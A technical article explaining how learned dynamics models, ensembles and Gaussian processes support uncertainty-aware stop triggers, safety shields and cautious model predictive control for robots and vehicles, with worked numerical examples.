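# Uncertainty-aware lookahead planning and reachability shields with learned dynamics

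## Why an agent must look ahead in order to stop in time

Uncertainty-aware lookahead planning and reachability shields are two families of methods that help an autonomous agent, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a computer program, avoid dangerous outcomes. In both, a model learned from data predicts where the agent's next actions would lead. The agent stops, asks for help or hands over to a safer controller if the predicted outcome is dangerous or the prediction is too uncertain to act on. The methods come partly from control engineering, where the equations of motion are often known in advance, and partly from machine learning, where they usually are not.

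Such an agent acts in steps. At step $t$ it is in a state $s_t$ (for a car, its position and speed), it takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves on to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A learned dynamics model is a function $\hat f$, fitted to recorded examples of such steps, that predicts the next state from the current state and action:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(s_t, a_t)$$

Feeding each prediction back into the model gives a forecast several steps long, and the number of steps is the horizon. Predicting every pixel of a camera image is wasteful, so many systems first compress the image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that list changes. A learned dynamics model that predicts latent states is called a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an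 extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The paper also notes that research communities now use the term quite differently, some of them for any general-purpose simulator.

### Two kinds of uncertainty and two ways to estimate them

A prediction can go wrong for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. For example, a model fitted to drives on dry asphalt predicts badly on gravel, and data from a few days of driving on gravel would fix that. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment. Gusts of wind push a car differently on every run, and no amount of data makes the next gust predictable. A car can keep driving through ordinary gusts with a wider margin, but on a surface that is out-of-distribution (unlike the data behind the model), nobody can say how wide the margin should be.

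An ensemble is a set of models that learn the same task from different starting points. They tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is thin, so their disagreement can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If each member $k$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, the total variance is the average of the $\sigma_k^2$, which estimates noise, plus the variance of the $\mu_k$, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. If two members predict stopping distances of 6 m and 14 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the total variance is 16.25 m². If both predict 10 m with a standard deviation of 4 m, it is 16 m². The totals are nearly equal, but more data would help only in the first case. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn against triggers that combine the two parts,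 because they may stop a robot for noise alone or accept a prediction that has no data behind it.

A Gaussian process gets its uncertainty from a formula instead of a vote. It rests on a kernel $k(x, x')$, a function that states how strongly the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other, usually less the further apart they lie. Here an input $x$ is a pair of state and action. Given $n$ recorded inputs with outputs $y$, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction at a new input $x$ has

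$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs and $k_x$ those between $x$ and each recorded input. The variance $v(x)$ is the epistemic part and $\sigma^2$ the aleatoric part. Close to the data the subtracted term is large and $v(x)$ shrinks; far away it vanishes and $v(x)$ returns to its starting value. That behaviour makes Gaussian processes attractive for safety work, but everything depends on the choice of kernel, and the exact computation grows with the cube of $n$. Engineers therefore tend to use them for systems with a few state variables, and ensembles for systems that run on images.

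### Reactive and anticipatory triggers

A stop trigger is a rule that halts the agent, hands over control or asks for help when some quantity crosses a threshold. A reactive trigger uses only the current state or input, while an anticipatory trigger uses predicted future states. *Sentinel*, a robot monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), is reactive. It measures abrupt changes in the robot's pattern of actions and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. It is designed to detect failures as they occur, not before.

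Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary traffic queue and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed $v$ at deceleration $b$ takes $v^2/2b$ metres, so the car needs 100/10 = 10 m, and two seconds, to stop. A detector that fires only when the car reaches the queue is therefore 10 m too late. If a camera recognises the queue from 8 m away and the car brakes immediately, it slows from 10 m/s to about 4.5 m/s before hitting the last vehicle.

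The car could also forecast its position, assuming it keeps its speed, and brake if the forecast reaches the queue. A half-second horizon covers only 5 m, so the car brakes with 5 m left and crashes at about 7 m/s, which is worse than with the camera. Looking ahead helps only if the horizon is long enough. The car needs 10 m to stop, so the horizon must be at least one second. If the car checks its forecast every tenth of a second, it travels a metre between checks, so the horizon must be a tenth of a second longer. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 m, so the constant-speed forecast must reach at least two seconds ahead.

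A simple rule such as "brake when the queue is 11 m away" would also work at 10 m/s, and it uses only the current distance. But someone had to calculate the 11 m beforehand, and that calculation is a forecast. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that when engineers compute safety rules in advance, the offline computation is itself a form of looking ahead. So a reactive trigger can act in time, provided its threshold already contains the right prediction for the situation.

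*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared failure monitoring with and without explicit prediction on robot manipulation. Its detector scores the current camera image for risk of failure. Its predictor takes the same image plus the actions the robot is about to execute, predicts the resulting latent state, and scores that. In one test, 75 simulated runs of a robot-control model named OpenVLA ended in failure. Both monitors caught 41 of these, the predictor alone caught 17, the detector alone caught 4, and neither caught 13. With a second control model, π0, the detector did better. It alone caught 9 of 60 failures, while the predictor alone caught 4.

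The predictor raised its first alarm only slightly earlier than the detector. Counting a missed failure as an alarm at the very end of the run, the predictor's first alarm came on average 41% of the way through a failed OpenVLA run, against 45% for the detector. For π0 the figures were 46% and 47%. A longer horizon did not help, since π0 alarms came slightly later with a horizon of 30 steps than with 10. For OpenVLA the predictor used a horizon of a single step, so long foresight cannot explain its advantage. A more likely explanation is that the predictor also received the proposed action, which the detector did not. Both monitors were trained on labels whose risk value rises steadily through every failed run, which probably taught them to detect early signs of failure. Used together, they raised the alarm before the failure began, on average by about 8% of the run's length for OpenVLA and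 4.5% for π0. Those averages exclude missed failures, and another model estimated when each failure began. On physical robots, Liu and colleagues only logged the alarms and let the robots continue, so the experiments did not test whether the alarms would prevent accidents.

### The point of no return

The car example contains the main definitions of the field. The failure set is the set of states that the agent must never enter. Let $d$ be the distance to the queue; the failure set is then every state with $d < 0$. Around it lies a larger set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided, whatever the agent does. For the car these are all states with

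$$d < \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

At $d = 8$ m and $v = 10$ m/s, no collision has happened yet, but one is already certain. The safe set is everything outside this larger set, meaning the states from which some policy (a rule for choosing actions) can avoid the failure set from then on. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in motor racing, defines its "maximal safe set" this way.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes the gap between the failure set and the doomed states around it as the basic problem of safety-critical control. An action can violate no constraint now and still make a later violation impossible to prevent. In one example, a chatbot advises a child to heat food in a bowl, and the harm comes minutes later when the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Zheng and colleagues call the doomed states the "inevitable failure set", while roboticists who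 study collisions call them inevitable collision states. Zheng and colleagues point out that a planner that waits to detect a problem cannot help once the vehicle is in one of these states. Readers need some care because terms vary across the literature. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, use "safe set" for everything outside the failure set, including doomed states, and "reactive" for any method that acts after an event has been identified, even one that relies on elaborate forecasts.

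The fallback policy, also called a backup, recovery or safety policy, is the controller that takes over when a trigger fires. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) requires two things of it. Once the system is inside a known terminal set, such as "standing still clear of traffic", the fallback must keep it there. From the states around that set, the fallback must bring the system into the set within a fixed time without entering the failure set on the way. The states from which it can do this form its recoverable set.

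A recoverable set is usually smaller than the safe set because it depends on a particular fallback and time limit. If the car's fallback brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², the car needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. At that speed, every state with between 10 m and 20 m of room is safe but not recoverable by that fallback. The time limit can also shrink the recoverable set. If the car's computer checks only one second of full braking, it cannot certify any speed above 5 m/s, even on an empty road.

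### When stopping is not safe

Halting is often a safe fallback for a slow robot on a factory floor, but not for an aircraft in flight. A quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs down, and switching off its motors makes it crash. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (Lim, Achermann et al., 2024) studied small aircraft that had to stay between 50 m and 120 m from the ground in the Swiss Alps, with a minimum turning radius of about 67 m and a maximum climb angle of 8.6 degrees. In terrain steeper than the aircraft can climb, it may enter an inevitable collision state long before it hits anything, after which a human pilot can do little.

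Lim and colleagues use circling at constant height as the aircraft's fallback. If one lap is free of collisions, every later lap is too, so checking one lap is enough to show that the fallback is safe indefinitely, as long as the aircraft holds the circle. The planner accepts only routes that begin and end in such circles. In the example they map, safe circles exist only over the flatter ground, so in some stretches of the valley the aircraft has nowhere safe to wait and must commit to flying through.

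A car can stand still, but only some places are suitable for stopping. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that the US road safety regulator is pressing developers over driverless cars that obstruct emergency services. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), similar incidents led Texas to require licences and emergency response plans from operators. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a proper end state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, to distinguish it from simply braking wherever the car happens to be. Zheng and colleagues add that even a verified safe stop relies on assumptions about other drivers, and may itself provoke a collision if those drivers break the rules.

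Stopping partway through an operation can also be dangerous outside driving. A robot arm that freezes with a pan of boiling water half off the stove leaves the kitchen unsafe. A program moving records between two databases loses data if it halts after deleting the old copies but before writing the new ones. In such cases, the fallback must finish or undo the operation, and the trigger must fire while at least one of these is still possible.

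### Three questions for a forward-looking trigger

Designers have built anticipatory triggers around three questions. One is whether the model's forecast for the current plan is reliable. This kind of trigger sums the model's epistemic uncertainty along the predicted path, or takes its maximum, and stops the agent if the result exceeds a threshold. Designers don't have to list the dangers in advance, which is useful when they are hard to list. However, unfamiliar states are often harmless, and the trigger can miss dangerous states that are familiar to the model.

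To determine whether the agent can still avoid danger, the designer computes a safety value for each state, which is the smallest margin to the failure set that the agent would ever have if it did its best from then on. For the car, that value is $d - v^2/10$. At a distance of 15 m and a speed of 10 m/s, it is +5 m. At 8 m and the same speed, it is −2 m, so no action can prevent a crash. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard method for computing these values. In principle it gives the full safe set, but exact solutions become impractical for systems with more than a handful of state variables.

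The third, narrower question is whether a known way back to safety remains. The trigger simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy and checks that the result ends in the terminal set. This takes one simulation instead of a search over everything the agent might do. However, as Kim and colleagues explain, such a trigger may override a harmless action merely because the fallback would have failed after it.

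The same car can get three different safety assessments. At 15 m from the queue and 10 m/s, it can still avoid a collision with 5 m to spare. If its only fallback is gentle braking, which needs 20 m, it has no known way to stop in time. If it has started to rain and all the car's data come from dry roads, its forecast is unreliable at any distance.

A shield is a component that applies such a test to every proposed action and replaces those it cannot certify. Control engineers call it a safety filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes it as a monitor joined to an intervention. According to the survey, the pair needs up-to-date state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback in case the computation fails. Bajcsy and Fisac likewise argue that detecting a danger is of little use unless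 the system also works out how to respond.

All three answers come from the learned model. If the model overestimates the car's brakes, the edge of the safe set moves too close to the queue and the trigger fires late. If it underestimates them, the car stops unnecessarily. If the data contain no queues, the trigger may not fire at all. Zheng and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees are only as good as its model, and that if neither the driving policy nor the shield accounts for icy roads, both fail on them. Planning can make matters worse through model exploitation, in which an optimizer tends to pick plans that look good only because of the model's errors. An uncertainty estimate is not an independent check, because it rests on the same data. Ensemble members trained only on dry roads may agree closely on a stopping distance in the rain, and Seo and colleagues caution that predictions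 can be wrong even in situations that count as familiar.

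## How one-step uncertainty is carried through a multi-step forecast

The variance formulas for ensembles and Gaussian processes describe a single prediction, but an anticipatory trigger depends on the uncertainty at the end of a forecast, which may be 30 predictions long. The first prediction starts from a known state, but the second starts from the output of the first, which is a range of possible states. The result of passing this range through a learned function rarely has an exact formula, so engineers approximate it.

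The approximation that needs the least computation passes only the average prediction from each step to the next. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that small errors can then build up quickly, with no measure of how good the forecast still is. The main alternatives are to follow a set of random samples through the forecast, or to summarise the range of predictions at every step by a mean and a covariance (which describes how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together).

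### Following particles through an ensemble

Chua and colleagues followed samples. Their method, PETS, uses an ensemble of five neural networks, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. PETS evaluates a planned sequence of actions as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each one an ensemble member.
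2. Draw each particle's next state from the normal distribution that its member predicts for the planned action.
3. Repeat until the horizon, then average the reward (a score for success at the task) over all particles.

The planner compares many action sequences this way, takes the first action of the best one, and then plans again. PETS is therefore a form of model predictive control. On a simulated running robot, two leading methods without a dynamics model needed 8 and 125 times as much experience as PETS.

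In the TS1 variant of PETS, each particle switches to a randomly chosen ensemble member at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same member for the whole forecast. Suppose a drone's miscalibrated motor pushes it sideways by the same unknown distance at every step, and the ensemble members' estimates of that distance have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. With TS∞, each particle drifts at its own constant rate, so after 25 steps the particles' positions have a standard deviation of 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 cm. With TS1, each particle gets a new drift at every step and the differences partly cancel, so the standard deviation is only √25 × 0.5 = 2.5 cm. The real motor has the same fault at every step, so 12.5 cm is the right figure for the engineers' uncertainty about the drone's position.

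Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated 20,000 trajectories of a similar system, $x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + \theta + w_k$, where $w_k$ is noise and $\theta$ is an unknown offset. If $\theta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and stays constant, it eventually contributes a standard deviation of $20\sigma$ to the predicted state. Redrawing $\theta$ at every step gives only about $3.2\sigma$, which understates its contribution sixfold. Dyro, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Particle MPC for Uncertain and Learning-Based Control*, also let each particle keep its own version of the dynamics from step to step.

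TS∞ also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at any step, by applying the variance split for a single prediction to the mean and variance of each member's particles. The estimates are rough. If five members share 20 particles equally, each has four, so about a quarter of the noise variance is counted as epistemic.

In the PETS experiments, the method of propagating uncertainty made little difference to the reward, and the type of model mattered more. But those experiments scored plans by their average over particles. A stop trigger depends on how far the particles spread, so the propagation method may matter much more for triggers. Chua and colleagues also found that a network's predicted variance can take any value far from the training data. It sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded, so they limited it to the range found during training. This prevents absurd values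 but doesn't make the variance informative far from the training data, where a trigger has to rely on disagreement between ensemble members.

### Gaussian processes and moment matching

With a Gaussian process, the model can propagate a whole distribution without samples. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe a method named PILCO that does this. It represents the state at time $t$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The Gaussian process predicts the change $\Delta_t$ to the next state, and PILCO averages this prediction over all the states the system might be in and all the functions that fit the data. The result is generally not normal. PILCO computes its mean $\mu_\Delta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\Delta$ and continues with a normal distribution that has the same two values,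 a technique called moment matching:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \mu_\Delta, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \Sigma_\Delta + \mathrm{cov}[s_t, \Delta_t] + \mathrm{cov}[\Delta_t, s_t].$$

The last two terms describe how the change depends on the state. They are positive when the system pushes outlying states further out, which makes the spread grow faster, and negative when it pulls those states back.

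Moment matching discards the shape of the distribution. Suppose a robot will pass a post 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right, with equal probability. The matched distribution has its mean on the post, so a trigger that uses this distribution may stop the robot even though neither path hits anything.

It also ignores the correlation between model errors at different steps. PILCO averages over all plausible functions afresh at every step, so it treats uncertainty about the model as new noise, much as TS1 does. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, call this independence assumption incorrect. A review, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), adds that the assumption can severely distort the estimated uncertainty along a trajectory.

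Hewing and colleagues describe an exact remedy based on sampling. It adds each sampled state to the Gaussian process as if it had been observed, so every later step comes from the same underlying function. The computation grows with the cube of the horizon. A faster version draws an approximate function once and follows it throughout, and in their examples its results were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They also tested a formula that needs no samples, which was nearly perfect when the unknown was a constant offset but clearly wrong when it multiplied the state. Some safety filters carry forward an ellipsoid meant to contain every possible state, rather than a distribution.

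### How a small error compounds

A worst-case calculation shows how fast a forecast can go wrong. Let $s_n$ be the true state after $n$ steps, $\hat s_n$ the forecast under the same actions, and $d_n$ the distance between them. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most $e$, and one step of the model stretches the difference between two states by a factor of at most $L$, known as the Lipschitz constant. The new error then has two parts:

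$$d_{n+1} \le \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_n, a_n) - \hat f(s_n, a_n)\|}_{\le\, L d_n} + \underbrace{\|\hat f(s_n, a_n) - f(s_n, a_n)\|}_{\le\, e}.$$

The old error is stretched and a new one is added. Starting from $d_0 = 0$, the bound is $e$ after one step, $e(1 + L)$ after two and $e(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. Summing the series gives

$$d_n \le e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $ne$ when $L = 1$. For $e = 0.01$ and $n = 30$, the bound is 0.30 if $L = 1$ and about 1.645 if $L = 1.1$. Doubling the horizon to 60 steps raises these to 0.60 and about 30. If $L = 0.9$, old errors shrink, and the bound never exceeds 0.10 however long the forecast.

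Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound for random dynamics, in which $L$ can be the smaller of the model's stretching factor and the true system's. They also showed that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so it cannot be improved in general. In practice, errors often partly cancel, which makes the actual error smaller than the bound.

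The bound can also underestimate the error, which is dangerous. This can happen when $e$ is set to the average error on test data, because $e$ must cover the worst case, including states outside the data. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out that the limit on stretching must also hold at the predicted states, not just at recorded ones. A forecast that has drifted away from the data may violate both conditions.

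Error accumulates faster in quantities that planners add up along a path. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a small one-step error can cause an error in the predicted total reward that grows with the square of the horizon. With $L = 1$ and a reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of state error, adding the bounds for steps 1 to 30 gives a bound of 0.01 × 465 = 4.65 on the total reward error.

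A forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks, but a faster car needs a longer horizon. At ten forecast steps per second, the car approaching a queue needs 11 steps at 10 m/s and 21 steps at 20 m/s. If $e$ is 1 cm and $L = 1.1$, the bound on the error is 19 cm after 11 steps and 64 cm after 21.

### Measured error growth

Measurements broadly support the role of $L$. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks on simulated linear systems with adjustable stability. In stable systems, where disturbances die out, the error soon levelled off. It grew quickly in systems close to instability and diverged too fast to plot in unstable ones. The system's dynamics affected the error more than the model's design did. A forecast for a robot balancing on one leg therefore deserves less trust than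 an equally long one for a cart rolling to a halt, even if both models have the same one-step error.

Choosing a model by its one-step accuracy can lead to the wrong choice for a multi-step forecast. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a test of how well world models capture simple physics, compared four models. It found that the error of one, MoSim, was relatively low over short horizons but grew exponentially over longer ones, while the errors of the other three changed less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell as the horizon lengthened, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

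The number of steps does not reliably indicate the error of a particular forecast. In *Acting upon Imagination*, Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021) had a simulated cart balance a pole by following old plans for up to 19 steps without replanning. The average forecast error grew with the number of steps, and grew sharply from about the seventh, but some 19-step forecasts were more accurate than the average one-step forecast.

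Designers have several ways to slow the growth. One is to take fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested this on recordings of robot arms and found that a single long prediction beat a chain of short ones for forecasts of 1.5 seconds or more. Another is to use a larger ensemble. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) judged five members inadequate for long forecasts and used 100. It also rescaled the signals inside each network, which significantly reduced compounding errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that such measures help but don't eliminate the problem, especially where a robot touches things and its motion changes abruptly.

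Lower forecast error does not guarantee better plans either. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, trained models to be accurate over several steps. Longer training horizons kept reducing the error, but on two tasks the reward eventually fell, and horizons of three to five steps worked best.

### Separating noise from ignorance

Particles used to simulate what might happen should vary only as much as the real system does. When their spread is used to show how far the forecast can be trusted, it should also include the model builders' uncertainty about that system.

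Suppose that gusts also push the drone at each step, by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Repeated real flights with the same faulty motor would have a spread of 5 cm after 25 steps. With uncertainty about the motor included, the correct spread is √(5² + 12.5²), or about 13.5 cm. TS1 gives 5.6 cm, which is wider than the spread of real flights but far narrower than the correct 13.5 cm. Hewing and colleagues compare the forecast with the outcomes of every system that might be the real one, so they criticise redrawing the model for too little spread. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with the behaviour of the actual system, so they criticise PETS-style sampling for too much.

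The effects of random disturbances such as gusts have to be separated from disagreement between models before propagation, because once a TS1 particle has shifted by 2 cm, its position doesn't show how much each contributed. The next prediction starts from the shifted state, which the real drone might never reach and where the model may be less accurate. A trigger that uses the combined spread then has both problems that Seo and colleagues warn of, needless stops and misplaced trust.

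Common uncertainty scores have a similar flaw. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists one such score, the largest noise variance predicted by any ensemble member. In the earlier stopping-distance example, this score is only 0.25 m² for the two members that disagree by 8 m, but 16 m² for the two that agree and predict large noise. A trigger based on this score would fire on the large predicted noise but miss the disagreement, which indicates that the model is uncertain about the dynamics.

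Frauenknecht and colleagues propose a method called Infoprop that separates the two at every step. It combines the ensemble's predictions into one mean $\bar\mu$ and one noise variance $\bar\Sigma$, and computes the members' disagreement $\Sigma^\Delta$ separately. It then draws a sample $\hat s$ as PETS would, but treats it as an imprecise measurement of the real next state. For a single state variable, the next state has

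$$\text{mean } \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \text{variance } (1 - K)\bar\Sigma, \qquad K = \frac{\bar\Sigma}{\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta}.$$

For the drone, $\bar\Sigma = 1$ and $\Sigma^\Delta = 0.25$, so $K = 0.8$. PETS-style samples have a variance of 1.25 per step, but Infoprop's states, averaged over many samples, have a variance of exactly 1, the same as the gusts. The remaining 0.2, or $1 - K$, measures how uncertain the real state is because of the disagreement. Infoprop converts this uncertainty to bits and records it separately. With perfect agreement, $K = 1$ and this uncertainty is zero.

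In a simple random walk, 1,000 Infoprop forecasts of 100 steps stayed close to the real distribution, while PETS-style forecasts from the same model soon spread too far. But Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's average is essentially unbiased and that its noise estimate is not too low. If the drone's real drift differs from the ensemble's average, Infoprop's forecasts will have the right spread but be centered in the wrong place. A trigger must therefore use the recorded doubt as well as the forecasts.

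### Why one unfamiliar step says little about later ones

The simplest trigger checks each predicted step separately and ends the forecast when the ensemble disagrees too much. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, used this rule in MACURA, a method that trains an agent partly on simulated experience. They argued that forecast length should not be fixed, because a model's accuracy depends on where it is used. MACURA ends a simulated run when disagreement exceeds a threshold based on typical first-step disagreement. Errors accumulate even if every step stays below the threshold, so MACURA also limits runs to ten steps.

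Infoprop limits both the uncertainty added by a single step and the total accumulated since the start of the forecast. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of the values found on real data, and the limit on the total allows for about 100 steps as precise as the best 1%. Frauenknecht and colleagues let MACURA and Infoprop forecast up to 100 steps on a simulated hopping robot. MACURA's forecasts were fairly consistent at first but not over long horizons, while Infoprop's remained consistent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit on the total, since Infoprop also generates its samples differently. In both methods, a needless stop only loses some simulated training data, whereas on a real machine it would interrupt the task.

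The compounding calculation shows why a per-step check fails. A one-step error of 0.01 looks the same at step 1 and step 30, but with $L = 1.1$ the accumulated error may exceed 1.6 by step 30. A larger one-step error can also fade. If one unfamiliar step adds an error of 0.1 and each later step halves it, less than 0.0001 remains ten steps later, and stopping would probably have been pointless. If each later step instead multiplies the error by 1.1, it can reach about 1.6 after 29 more steps. Adding up the uncertainty, as Infoprop does, catches slow accumulation, but it gives an early error the same weight whether the system later shrinks or magnifies it.

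A per-step check also measures uncertainty at the predicted state, which may not be the state the machine will reach. Suppose a car's forecast misses a patch of ice and continues along a familiar dry road. The ensemble's predictions agree at every later step, while the real car would be sliding into the verge. Low disagreement at step 20 shows only that the training data covers the predicted state.

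## Model predictive control that penalizes uncertainty along the plan

Once a forecast comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, a planner can use that estimate to choose between plans, before any stop trigger has to fire. PETS makes little use of it, since Chua and colleagues pick the candidate with the highest predicted reward. To make such a planner cautious, its designer can subtract a charge for uncertainty at every step. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the planner then looks for the actions that maximise

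$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[\hat r(\hat s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, u(\hat s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an uncertainty score such as the disagreement of an ensemble, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the planner gives up to avoid one unit of uncertainty.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. Plan A follows a familiar corridor and has a predicted reward of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1. Plan B crosses a courtyard that hardly appears in the robot's data, and has a predicted reward of 30 and a total uncertainty of 6. With a weight of 3 on uncertainty, the robot takes the courtyard, and with a weight of 5 it takes the corridor. The choice flips at a weight of 4, where both plans score 6.

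The designer could instead forbid any plan with an uncertainty above 4, which excludes plan B however high its reward, whereas a high enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. For example, if plan B's reward rose to 300, it would win by 270 to 5 even with a penalty weight of 5. If the limit were 0.5, neither plan would pass, and the robot would need a rule for that case, such as stopping or calling an operator.

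| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with weight 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 30 − 18 = 12 | B |
| Penalty with weight 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 30 − 30 = 0 | A |
| Limit of 4 | passes | fails | A |
| Limit of 0.5 | fails | fails | stop or ask |

### One planning cycle

A planner cannot score every possible sequence of actions, so most planners of this kind score a random sample and improve it over a few rounds. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, used the cross-entropy method. In one of their simulated tasks, a planning cycle went roughly as follows:

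1. Draw 128 action sequences, each 30 steps long, from a normal distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the ensemble and compute its score, including any charge for uncertainty.
3. Keep the ten best sequences and refit the mean and variance of the distribution to them.
4. After three such rounds, execute the first action of the resulting plan, observe the new state and start again.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a similar method that weights sequences by their scores, commonly in proportion to $\exp(J/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the best sequences. With $\tau = 5$ and a penalty weight of 3, plan B would get 73% of the weight and plan A 27%. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) combines the two ideas by taking a weighted average of only the top-scoring sequences, and adds a learned estimate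 of the reward beyond the horizon.

As with moment matching, averaging routes to the left and right of a post may produce one that hits it. *ELVIS* (2026), a planner for robots that see with cameras, therefore replaces the single normal distribution with a mixture of several, so that distinct routes stay separate. The sampling planners in Younger's *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) take a simpler precaution. They run the averaged plan through the model once more and, if it breaks the safety constraint, execute the best single sequence instead.

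### Penalty, constraint or deferral

The weight in a soft penalty has a clear meaning if it reflects how much reward the model's errors could cost. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, start from the inequality

$$\eta \ge \hat\eta - C,$$

where $\eta$ is the average total reward that the agent really earns, $\hat\eta$ is the average that the model predicts, and $C$ limits the overestimate. If the charge for uncertainty is always at least $C$, the penalized score is a pessimistic estimate, and plan B in the example would really earn at least 12 on average with a weight of 3. But $C$ depends on the difference between the model and the real system, which nobody can measure directly, so designers use the ensemble's disagreement as a stand-in. Even a correct lower bound on average reward does not make a plan safe, because a plan that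 crashes once in a hundred runs can still have a high average.

With a constraint, the designer does not have to set how much reward offsets a unit of uncertainty. The simplest constraint limits $u$ at each step. A total of 6 might come from 30 steps of 0.2 each or from one step of almost 6, and only a per-step limit treats these differently. However, forecast errors can build up over many steps that each stay within the limit, so a cautious designer also needs to limit the total.

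A chance constraint limits the probability of entering the failure set $F$. Vlastelica and colleagues add a large cost for every step at which

$$P(\hat s_t \in F) > \delta.$$

The planner estimates the probability of a collision at each step by fitting a normal distribution to the particles. Suppose a drone is predicted to pass 2 m from a wall. If the prediction's standard deviation is 0.5 m, the probability of touching the wall is about 0.003%. If it is 1 m, the probability is 2.3%, which exceeds a 1% limit. The limit applies to each step separately, so over 30 steps it could permit a total risk of up to 30%.

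More uncertainty can make a chance constraint easier to satisfy. If a post 10 cm wide stands directly on the drone's predicted path, a standard deviation of 5 cm gives a 68% probability of being inside the post at that step. With a standard deviation of 5 m, the probability is only 0.8%, because the forecast spreads over mostly empty space, and the plan satisfies the 1% limit. A chance constraint for small obstacles therefore needs a separate limit on epistemic uncertainty.

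A penalty or constraint does not necessarily stop the agent. When every sampled sequence in Younger's experiments broke the constraint, the samplers ranked the sequences by how badly they broke it and continued with the least bad. To defer, the agent needs another rule that detects this case and hands control to something else. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes SPOWL, which switches between planning and a separately trained safe policy to limit the damage from an inaccurate world model. In experiments, SPOWL had nearly zero safety violations across a range of simulated control tasks.

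A rule that stops when no plan passes can also be triggered because the planner did not search enough. If one random sequence in 1,000 is acceptable, a first round of 128 sequences contains none 88% of the time. As Younger points out, the chance of finding an acceptable sequence falls as the safe region shrinks or the horizon grows, and failing to find one does not show whether the safe set is empty or the sample was too small.

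### Earlier work, 1996 to 2020

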